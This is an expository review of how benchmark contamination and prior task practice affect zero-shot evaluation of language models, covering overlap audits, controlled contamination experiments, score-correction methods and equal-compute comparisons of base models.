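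Iyer and colleagues tested OPT-IML-Max on three outside benchmarks: MMLU; BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks; and RAFT, a set of practical text-classification tasks. The table gives the base model's score first and OPT-IML-Max's second.

| Size | BBH, 3-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, 5-shot | RAFT, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 27.9 → 26.5 | 23.5 → 34.9 | 25.9 → 29.5 | 49.1 → 55.9 |
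| 30B | 28.4 → 30.9 | 24.2 → 46.3 | 26.1 → 43.2 | 59.1 → 69.3 |
| 175B | 30.2 → 35.7 | 27.3 → 49.1 | 34.2 → 47.1 | 63.2 → 79.3 |

The zero-shot gain on MMLU is about 22 points for both larger models, against 2.5 and 5.5 points on BBH. Tuning on the MMLU-derived tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions could explain the larger gain on MMLU. Iyer and colleagues state that they downloaded version 2.6 of that collection, and they don't mention removing any MMLU tasks. But they don't list the individual tuning tasks, so it is unknown whether the models were tuned on the MMLU-derived ones.

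The large gain doesn't settle the question, because tuning can evidently raise MMLU scores a great deal without MMLU-derived tasks. Google's FLAN-T5, whose developers did remove such tasks, scores 54.9% on MMLU with five examples, while its base model scores 25.9%, an even larger gain. Iyer and colleagues also scored the two benchmarks differently. They used likelihood for MMLU, where the base models were close to the 25% expected from guessing, and exact match on freely written answers for BBH.

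If MMLU-derived tasks did remain, they would have favoured OPT-IML-Max in the comparison with FLAN-T5. Yet the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max still scored lower zero-shot than the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 (49.1% against 53.7%), so the conclusion that it lags on MMLU holds either way.

In trial runs with the ordinary tuning split, the 30-billion-parameter model scored between 34.5% and 42.5% zero-shot on MMLU's validation questions. OPT-IML-Max, which was tuned on extra tasks, scored 46.3% on the test questions. The extra tasks include ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, which all have multiple-choice questions, so practice on these is a plausible reason for the difference. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and the trial runs used various mixtures of data.

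### Three models called T0

The T0 family has the same naming problem. T0+ and T0++, often written T0p and T0pp, differ from T0 only in the datasets added to their tuning data. The additions for T0++ include every SuperGLUE dataset except the two on entailment, RTE and the CommitmentBank.

| Test | T0 | T0+ | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | Cross-task | Supervised | Supervised |
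| WiC (word sense) | Cross-task | Cross-task | Supervised |
| RTE (entailment) | Cross-task | Cross-task | Cross-task |

All nine tests are zero-shot if the prompt has no solved examples. But if a paper reports a WiC score as "T0, zero-shot" when it used T0++, which was trained on WiC, that score is the result of ordinary supervised training.

Iyer and colleagues' description of their baseline could cause this confusion. In the introduction to their results, they say they compared OPT-IML with T0pp on T0's evaluation tasks. In the detailed section and the table, they name a different version, which was tuned without the additional datasets and only on prompts that keep each dataset's original task. That version was the right choice because T0pp had trained on two of the tests in the table, WiC and WSC. T0pp appears in the comparison with OPT-IML-Max, where it scores 46.7% on MMLU zero-shot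 and 33.7% with five examples.

### An audit of six million examples

Chanda and colleagues searched a much newer collection while studying how to divide a tuning budget among 309 tasks drawn from FLAN, T0, SuperGLUE, Tülu 3 (an openly documented set of tuning data) and other sources. They compared 6,072,160 examples with six benchmarks, looking first for exact copies after removing punctuation, capitalization and prompt wording, then for shared 13-grams.

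They found no exact copies. The 13-gram search flagged less than 1% of the questions in five of the six benchmarks, including 112 of 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the sixth, a set of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, it flagged 275 of 1,324, or 20.8%.

Chanda and colleagues rightly say that a flagged question is not proof of contamination, because mathematics problems often share standard phrases and expressions. But they did not investigate further, and nobody appears to have read the 275 problems. Reading them would take a few hours and is worth doing because the tuning data includes NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset. Until then, the share of contaminated problems in this benchmark could be anywhere from near zero to a fifth, or higher still because 13-gram matching misses paraphrases.

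Two other gaps weaken the audit. Chanda and colleagues list a search for paraphrases among their methods but give no results for it. They also say the FLAN portion of their data has about 17.5 million examples, nearly three times the number they audited, so the search may have covered only part of the data.

The Tülu 3 portion came from its developers' own decontaminated release, which excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of the evaluation suite. The decontamination software can match full texts, n-grams or embeddings, and can delete the matching training examples. According to its documentation, limits on the number of search results may leave some matches in place. Like OPT-IML's 1% threshold, a rule applied to each dataset separately lets through small overlaps, which can add up across many datasets. Deleting the individual matches is safer and preserves the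 rest of a useful dataset.

Chanda and colleagues distinguish leaked test items from relatedness between training and test tasks, which they consider normal in general-purpose tuning. That is fair for comparing mixtures of training data, which is their purpose. But showing that a model can do unfamiliar kinds of task mainly requires ruling out relatedness, and an audit of copied items can't do that.

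### Checking the training data of agents

Developers now also tune models as agents that carry out long jobs on a computer. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), Zou, Ma and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,535 such jobs, collected solutions from a stronger model, and tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 of the resulting records. They call each job a task, but in OPT-IML's terms it is closer to a single example.

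Their overlap check had two stages. They first compared the instructions for every training job with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, using several measures:

- exact matches of the full text, or of 13 or 14 consecutive tokens
- the Jaccard similarity of 5-grams
- the similarity of the words used, with rare words counting for more (TF-IDF)
- shared 8-grams that include mathematical symbols

For each benchmark, they kept all exact matches and the 5 or 10 closest pairs on each of the other measures. This left 190 pairs. In the second stage, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read both descriptions in full and judged whether one copied or lightly paraphrased the other, including cases where only the names had changed. It classified none of the pairs as contaminated or uncertain.

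This is a clear improvement on n-grams alone. A model can review pairs far faster than a person and could correctly judge both the free paraphrase of the pencil problem and the baker problem. But it reviewed only 190 of almost 5 million possible pairs, and word-based measures chose those 190. No pair scored above 0.006 on 5-gram similarity or 0.084 on TF-IDF, so most of the texts it compared were unrelated. These measures might have missed a paraphrase that shared few words with the test item. One simple check would be to plant paraphrased test items in the training data and count how many the procedure catches, but Zou and colleagues don't describe doing this.

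The comparison also covered only the instructions. An agent's job includes files, tools and a record of someone solving it, and any of these could overlap with a benchmark even if the instructions don't. The agents that wrote the jobs researched real code repositories and issue reports, which benchmark authors may also have used.

Zou and colleagues also checked for copied items, and they specify that shared tools, subject knowledge or ways of working don't count as contamination. Their model gained about 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on jobs carried out through a computer's command line, the same kind of job the benchmark contains. Even with no copied items, this is at best a cross-dataset result. Their tests on school mathematics are further from the training data, though the training jobs include a good deal of scientific calculation.

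### Using the models to find related tasks

Text searches miss tasks that call for the same skill in different words. The method that Chanda and colleagues used to choose their tuning mixture suggests a way to look for these directly. They tuned a separate copy of a model on each task and measured how well each copy predicted the answers to the other tasks. For tasks i and j, with data D_i and D_j, the score is

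S(i, j) = ½ [ mean over D_j of log( p_i(y|x) / p_j(y|x) ) + mean over D_i of log( p_j(y|x) / p_i(y|x) ) ]

Here p_i(y|x) is the probability that the model tuned on task i gives the correct answer y for the input x. Suppose a model tuned on paraphrase gives correct entailment answers a probability of 0.6, and a model tuned on entailment gives them 0.9. The first term is log(0.6/0.9), or about −0.41. A score near zero means each model does almost as well on the other's task as the model tuned on that task.

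Computing the scores for all 309 tasks took about 16 GPU-hours, so this kind of check is practical for a collection of that size. But it would not work as an overlap check in its present form. Chanda and colleagues found that 206 of the tasks had scores near zero with one another, and so many tasks can hardly all be duplicates. More likely, the base model could already do much of what these tasks required, so it mattered little which of them a copy of the model had trained on.

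Comparing each tuned copy with the base model would show how much training on one task improves performance on another. Some of the improvement could still come from learning to answer "yes" or "no", so the comparison would need a control task with the same answer format but unrelated content.

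## How far exposure to a task raises its zero-shot score

Finding a test task in a model's training data does not show how much that exposure raised the score. Training on the test items themselves (item contamination) can add an item effect, and training on other examples of the task (task contamination) can add a task effect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may solve it by something like muscle memory. Because the next problem is new to both models, this difference is a task effect only.

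### Four ways to look for exposure

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, made the first systematic attempt to measure such effects in zero-shot and few-shot tests. They tested 12 models: five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven open models with about 7 billion parameters, including OPT, LLaMA and its tuned versions Alpaca and Vicuna. The tests were 16 classification datasets, among them RTE, BoolQ and the CommitmentBank, plus the database-query dataset Spider. They looked for exposure in four ways:

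- Data inspection: they searched the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna for telltale wording, such as "entailment", and read the matches.
- Example extraction: they asked each model to write training examples for a task, and took success as a sign of exposure even if the examples matched no real ones.
- Membership inference: they checked whether a model's answer to a Spider question was identical to the reference query.
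- Chronology: they compared results on datasets released before and after the collection of a model's training data.

Li and Flanigan rate the first three methods as high in precision but low in recall. A hit is strong evidence of exposure, but a miss is only weak evidence against it, since the examples may be in an unexpected format or the model may fail to reproduce them. Chronology is high in recall but low in precision, because it should catch most exposure that raises scores but also picks up any other difference between old and new datasets.

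The high precision is doubtful for example extraction, because a model that knows what sentiment classification is can invent a film review and label it without having seen any dataset. Two of the GPT models, whose training data ended in 2021, wrote examples for two datasets released in 2023, FOMC (statements about US monetary policy) and NewsMet (metaphors in headlines). The simpler explanation is that the models invented these examples, but it is also possible, as Li and Flanigan suggest, that OpenAI trained on the prompts that FOMC's creators sent when they tried out GPT-3 models.

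### Older datasets and newer ones

The 12 models and 16 classification datasets make 192 pairs. In 136 of them the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, and in 56 it came out afterwards. For each pair, Li and Flanigan asked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the dataset's most common label. Their published scores give these counts:

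| Prompt | Dataset released before | Dataset released after |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (12.5%) |
| Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

The gap is large, but exposure is only one possible cause, since the newer datasets might be harder. Li and Flanigan left out datasets known to be difficult, such as GSM8K, and checked how well fine-tuned models do on the rest. Those scores show no trend with release year (R² = 0.001).

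This answers one version of the objection well. But a fine-tuned model learns from examples what the labels mean, while a zero-shot model has only the prompt. Several of the newer datasets call for specialised judgements, such as whether a statement is "hawkish" or "dovish". A dataset can be as easy to learn from examples as RTE and still be harder to label from a one-line description.

The choice of datasets is a bigger problem. The 56 later pairs involve only seven datasets, and four of those supply 44 of the pairs. One is CREPE, which asks whether a question rests on a false assumption. Its most common label covers 72.8% of the items, and no model scored higher than that zero-shot. Another is NLI4Wills, which is about legal wills. Four of the models could have seen it in training, and all four also scored below the majority-label baseline zero-shot. Li and Flanigan's significance test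 treats the pairs as independent even though many share a dataset, so the evidence is weaker than the test's 99% confidence level suggests.

Many of the low scores also look like format failures. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, scored 0.3% zero-shot on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels, but 91.7% with examples in the prompt. Possible exposure is evidently not enough to produce a good score, since OPT could have been trained on all nine of the older datasets but beat the baseline zero-shot on only three.

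Li and Flanigan argue that instruction tuning does not explain why scores rose across the GPT-3 series, because between two successive tuned versions, scores rose on older datasets but fell on newer ones. However, the drop depends on whether the prompt includes examples. Zero-shot scores fell on five of the seven newer datasets, while few-shot scores rose on five.

The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51 later pairs where it also failed to write examples of the task. Excluding pairs where the model could write examples partly creates this result. This filter removed five pairs, all from the three newest GPT models, which scored between 54% and 62% zero-shot on FOMC, where the baseline is 49.4%. If models that can write an example of a task also tend to be able to do the task, the filter removes successes.

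The result also describes models released between 2020 and 2023. It no longer holds in general, since current models do well on many tests written after their training.

### Counting examples in Alpaca, Vicuna and Spider

Inspecting the tuning data gives more direct evidence. The table lists every case where Li and Flanigan found task examples in that data. The last column shows the change in accuracy from the base model, LLaMA, averaged over zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

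| Model | Dataset | Examples found | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | SST-2 | 8 | +14.6 |
| Alpaca | NewsMet | 4 | +7.2 |
| Vicuna | RTE | 33 | +10.6 |
| Vicuna | WNLI | 33 | +7.7 |
| Vicuna | QNLI | 28 | +10.0 |
| Vicuna | FOMC | 1 | −5.4 |

Scores rose in all five cases with more than one example, by 10 points on average. In the 18 cases where the search found no examples, they fell by an average of 2.3 points. So there is an association, but those 18 changes ranged from −23.2 to +24.2 points, so a 10-point rise is not unusual even without examples.

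Alpaca's rise of 24.2 points was on CREPE. Most of it comes from the zero-shot score, which went from 20.4% to 67.2% but stayed below the majority baseline. Alpaca had probably learned to reply with a valid label. The gain on SST-2 may have a similar cause, because LLaMA already scored 93.6% there with examples in the prompt. Vicuna's three gains, on RTE, WNLI and QNLI, are not independent. The three datasets share the search term "entailment", so their counts may largely refer to the same examples. Vicuna also lost 23.2 points on the CommitmentBank, another entailment dataset.

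For Spider, Li and Flanigan left the names of the database's tables and columns out of the prompt. A model that still reproduces the reference query exactly has probably seen it, although some names are easy to guess. They then supplied the names and measured accuracy as the share of queries that worked. Across the 12 models, the number of exact matches correlated strongly with accuracy. The text reports R = 0.88, but a caption reports R² = 0.88, which would make R about 0.94.

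Either figure is compatible with a simpler explanation, that better models guess more names and write better queries. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they cannot tell how much contamination improved performance. The correlation also uses matches on Spider's development set, which supplied the accuracy scores, so it points to an item effect and only weakly supports a claim about task contamination.

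### Experiments that control what the model sees

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding what goes into the training data. Suppose they train a model on half of a test and then score it on both halves. Let G_seen and G_unseen be its gains over the original model on each half. Then

task effect = G_unseen

item effect = G_seen − G_unseen

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, used a related design with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model. They split each dataset into three equal parts: one for fine-tuning, one for testing and an "in-domain" part with more examples of the task. They continued pretraining the model on either the in-domain part or the test part, mixed with ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned it. The table shows exact-match scores for SQuAD and the Children's Book Test, and Rouge-L for SAMSum,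 a dataset of chat summaries.

| Training | SQuAD | Children's Book Test | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 41.8 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| In-domain part, then fine-tuning | 52.4 | 44.2 | 26.4 |
| Test part, then fine-tuning | 53.4 | 52.1 | 27.0 |

On SQuAD, training on new questions added 10.7 points, and seeing the actual test questions added only 0.9 more. On the Children's Book Test, seeing the test questions had a clear effect of 7.9 points, but training on new questions had three times that effect. Palavalli and colleagues conclude that in-domain data is often as useful as the test data.

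The largest gain on SQuAD is the first, from 1.2 to 41.8, and it required no test items. Much of it presumably comes from the model learning to give short answers. Every contaminated model in this study was also fine-tuned on the task, so the study measures how much test items add to fine-tuning, not how much they would add to a zero-shot score.

Exposure in the wrong form can even lower a score. When pretraining included SQuAD's test questions and answers without the passages, the model scored 38.8, lower than with fine-tuning alone. Palavalli and colleagues tested only one small model and added the test data at the end of pretraining, when a model is most likely to retain it.

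Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, to the training data. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to nearly perfect.

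This was a pure item effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to roughly zero at every dose they report. But the uncontaminated models could not solve the problems either, so a task effect was unlikely to show up in the scores. The doses were also large. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies equal about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's.

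Their next experiment did separate the two effects. They fine-tuned the models on MATH's training problems and measured the loss on the test solutions. The loss fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and rose for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were therefore getting better at the task while forgetting the memorised solutions, and their rising test loss reflected only the forgetting.

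Item effects can also be measured within a single model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted some benchmark questions into pretraining 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and held out 10,000 others. Both groups come from the same benchmarks, so the effect of task practice cancels out when they are compared. After a long stretch of further training, the effects of 4 and 144 repetitions were still statistically significant, but those of 12 and 36 were not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, so this design may not reliably detect small effects.

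Without held-out questions from the same test, an evaluation can't separate the effect of remembering answers from the effect of practice on that style of problem. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another copy, tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three repetitions of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%, but the 10.8-point difference can't be divided between the two effects. A third copy, tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so training on the benchmarks raised the score less than adding many more clean examples did.

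### When leaked items help with the rest of the test

The clearest separation so far comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach the model enough to solve it. They split three benchmarks in half: MuSR (long stories that require several steps of reasoning), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short programming problems). They then tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both halves.

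| Benchmark and training data | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half | Item effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact or semantic duplicates | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 2 | 7 | −5 |

The task effect is at least as large as the item effect in every row except perhaps MBPP's exact duplicates, where the two are about equal. A negative item effect makes little sense, so these estimates are probably uncertain by several points.

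The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call this generalisation shallow. In OPT-IML's terms, the model improved in the supervised setting but hardly at all across datasets. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the related benchmarks are weak comparisons. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one paired with MuSR, and the one paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions.

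They also tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to MuSR's items, and accuracy barely changed. They take this to mean that similarity of topic does not explain the gains. But even the closest texts in the data they searched did not resemble a MuSR problem. A better control would be to tune on newly written stories of the same kind as MuSR's that duplicate no test item. If those also raised the score by 20 points, the duplicates would have helped only as practice on that kind of problem.

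Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of benchmark items. In a further experiment, synthetic duplicates at this more realistic rate raised accuracy on held-out MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. The estimated rate must come from other benchmarks, since they found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The result therefore shows that a small share of duplicates can raise scores, but not that natural duplicates have inflated any model's MuSR score.

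Training on leaked test items does not always improve accuracy on the rest of the test. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tuned Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in half of Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy rose on that half and stayed about the same on the other. They found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B on questions about science and finance. One likely reason for the difference from MuSR is that Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained extensively on mathematics and had little left to learn about the task. MuSR's stories may also be more alike than Omni-MATH's problems, so learning to solve some helps more with the others.

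### Correcting a contaminated score

If evaluators knew which answers a model had memorised, they could try to estimate its score without them. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test items into the training data a known number of times. Evaluators can use these items to learn what memorisation looks like in that model, then estimate how likely it is that the model memorised each of the other items.

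Their best general method combines two estimates. For item i, let y_i be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let m_i be the estimated probability that the item leaked, and c_i the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly anyway. The corrected score is

μ = (1/n) Σ_i [ m_i c_i + (1 − m_i) y_i ]

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, the question has a 90% chance of having leaked, and a model that had not seen it would have a 40% chance of getting it right. The question then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

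Wei, Li and colleagues tested this on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, with test items added for one model in each pair. They drew sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked, and compared the estimates with the clean model's true score. The table shows the typical error in points.

| Leaked items | No correction | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
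| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The method works very well when heavily repeated items leaked at random. It increases the error when the leaked items were easy, because the model would have got them right anyway. When they were hard, it removes only about half of the error. Single copies are almost impossible to detect, but they have little effect on the score. In practice nobody knows which of these cases applies, and popular questions that many websites repeat are unlikely to be a random sample.

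The correction also removes only the item effect. Wei, Li and colleagues count any help that leaked items give with other items as generalisation, so they leave it in. That is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but in a case like MuSR, where the unseen half gained as much as the seen half, the corrected score would still be about 20 points above the model's score without practice.

Other researchers try to suppress memorised answers while the model is writing. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that the usual way of judging these methods is misleading. They tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K's training questions to get a clean model, then trained it further on half of the test questions. Average accuracy on the whole test rose from about 22% to 54%. Both models had practised the task, so most of this gain presumably comes from having seen test questions,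 though the second model also had more practice.

The existing method LNE-blocking brought the contaminated model's average to within 2.4 points of the clean one's. Hou and colleagues compared the two models question by question, using 50 answers to each, and found that LNE-blocking had left some questions too easy and made others too hard, and these errors cancelled in the average. Their own measure averages the gaps within groups of questions of similar difficulty. On that measure, the gap between the two models was 0.326 without any intervention, 0.293 with LNE-blocking, and 0.191 with their new method, which steers the model away from its single most likely answer.

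There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel on the next model or test, so even an evaluator who needs only the average can't count on it. When the leaked questions were paraphrases, all three models that Hou and colleagues tested ended up further from their clean versions with LNE-blocking than without it.

### Detecting exposure from a model's answers

Outsiders usually have neither the training data nor a version of the model that wasn't trained on the benchmark. To help them detect contamination, a benchmark's creators can watermark its text before release. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), 1-billion-parameter models trained on watermarked questions showed a statistical trace, which was stronger when the training data contained more copies of the questions and when scores rose more. The method doesn't work for benchmarks already released without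 a watermark.

Lan and colleagues look for memorised answers instead. They make the model answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, and compare its accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on versions with new wording and new numbers. A model that remembers the answers should do better on the originals, while one that has to work them out should do about equally well on both.

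The developers of Qwen2.5-Math confirmed using training problems from MATH. The model answered 49.3% of those problems correctly in their original form, 43.1% when they were paraphrased with the same numbers, and 31.3% when the numbers were changed. Most of the advantage over the versions with new numbers remained after paraphrasing. Older methods that ask a model to complete a question from its opening words did much worse after paraphrasing, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.8% to 17.6%.

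The method needs questions whose numbers can be changed, and a closed model may not obey an instruction to skip its reasoning. It also detects only whether a model has seen the particular test questions, not whether it has practised similar ones. Lan and colleagues used GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems published after Qwen2.5-Math's training, as their clean benchmark. The model scored 23.3% on the original problems and 22.2% on the altered versions, so the test correctly found no sign of memorised answers. But Qwen2.5-Math had trained on similar problems from GSM8K, so its zero-shot score on GSM1K would still reflect that practice.

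## Base models that have already practised the test task, and testing after equal practice

The measured gain isolates the effect of instruction tuning only if the base model has not already had similar training. That was a fairly safe assumption for OPT in 2022, but it is a poor one for many base models released since late 2023, because their developers included instruction data, or text chosen because it resembles test tasks, in pretraining.

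Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term covers any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training, so it is broader than task contamination. A developer who tries ten mixtures of web text and keeps the one with the best MMLU score has trained on the test task, even without adding any exam questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating. A model meant to answer questions should presumably practise answering them. But models differ in how much they have practised, and developers rarely publish enough data for anyone to tell how much.

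### How practice gets into pretraining

The most direct way to give a base model practice at the test task is to mix instruction data into its pretraining text, as the developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo did. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by running many trials and comparing benchmark scores. Hugging Face's public leaderboard counts all of these as base models, which it lists separately from tuned models to keep comparisons fair.

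Filters for web text can have the same effect. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filter, is a small classifier that keeps web pages resembling a set of good examples. The examples include OpenHermes-2.5, an instruction-tuning dataset, which the developers chose after testing various candidates against benchmarks. The pretraining corpus Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion tokens of web text that models rephrased, some of it as questions and answers.

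In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study done largely at Apple, researchers explicitly chose pretraining text to match benchmarks. They converted more than 14,000 benchmark training examples and 10 million web documents into vectors, then ranked the documents by similarity to each example. A document's score was its best rank for any example. The researchers trained a classifier to predict these scores for the whole corpus and pretrained models on the top-scoring 10% of the text.

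Selecting training text to target ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, let models reach the same average score with about half the compute used by models trained on DCLM-Baseline, or about a fifth of that used by models trained on unfiltered text. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Filter | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
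|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The differences are small but favour the benchmarks the filter targeted. They are much larger when the filter targets a single benchmark. In shorter training runs, two pretrained-only models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, scored 48.8 and 15.6 on TriviaQA. The filter targeted TriviaQA for the first model and HellaSwag for the second.

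These results come from ordinary web pages that happened to be useful for the tests, not from copied test items. Filtering with the benchmarks' test questions instead of their training questions changed the average by 0.1 points, and removing overlapping text from the corpus lowered it by only 0.2. Even the best-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any benchmark example (a cosine similarity of about 0.5). None of the overlap checks described earlier would flag such pages, and it is hard to argue that they should.

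### Fifty-six base models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much this practice matters. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and checked that none of the technical reports mentioned fine-tuning. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when such reports began to describe these practices, and tested every model on MMLU and GSM8K with five solved examples in the prompt.

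Newer models also tend to have had more pretraining, so a fair comparison has to hold compute constant. A standard estimate of pretraining compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this measure, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens used roughly as much as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

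A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy, and C is its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- c_e is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the max term is zero and extra compute doesn't help.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
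- θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose α is 0.12 per tenfold increase in compute. An older model with 100 times the compute at which MMLU scores start to rise would then score 25% + 24% = 49%, and a newer model with the same compute would score 49% plus θ.

The estimate of θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, both statistically significant. The equation explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

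Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal, often from chance level, while newer ones improved little. The newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant on either test.

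The change was most striking for Qwen 1.5, Llama 2 and Pythia. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 at any given compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families had nearly the same scores at a given compute. Pythia's pretraining corpus probably contains little that resembles the tests, whereas Qwen 1.5's includes instruction data.

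Heavy fine-tuning did not erase all the differences between models, since those trained with more compute still scored higher. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the untouched originals. This produced a gap much like the one between newer and older models, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed it. So a difference in practice is enough to create such a gap, and the correction works on a gap known to come from practice.

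The fine-tuning settings may also have suited the older models better. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, until the researchers reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step). To test this explanation on MMLU, they gave the newer models the best of five learning rates and kept the original rates for the older models. The newer models' lead moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points, so the MMLU result holds up well. The researchers describe no such check for GSM8K.

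The GSM8K result is also less precise. In a related analysis with a more flexible curve for compute, the lead after fine-tuning was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a real difference of up to about 6 points, but practice evidently still accounts for most of the original 19-point lead.

The date itself probably doesn't matter. Moving the cut-off to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, and so did splitting the models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and these leads also became statistically insignificant after equal fine-tuning.

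### Practice at multiple choice, or memorised questions?

The newer models might instead have seen MMLU's questions. To separate the two explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by the likelihood a model assigns to the full text of each answer. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's style, listing the four options and having the model pick one, newer models had a large lead, about the same size as on MMLU.

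They also scored MMLU by the likelihood of each full answer, without listing the options, and the newer models' lead became small and insignificant.

This is good evidence for practice, because the questions and right answers were the same in both formats, so a model that remembered the answers should have done better in both. The newer models seem to have learned how to handle a list of options. It is unlikely that so many models instead memorised the questions together with their answer letters on three tests, though that would also help only in the second format. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice data for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on the reformatted ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice data doesn't need to resemble the test questions closely.

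No equivalent experiment exists for GSM8K, where the lead was much larger. Hugging Face's staff had noted that some instruction datasets included GSM8K, so memorised items may well account for more of the lead there.

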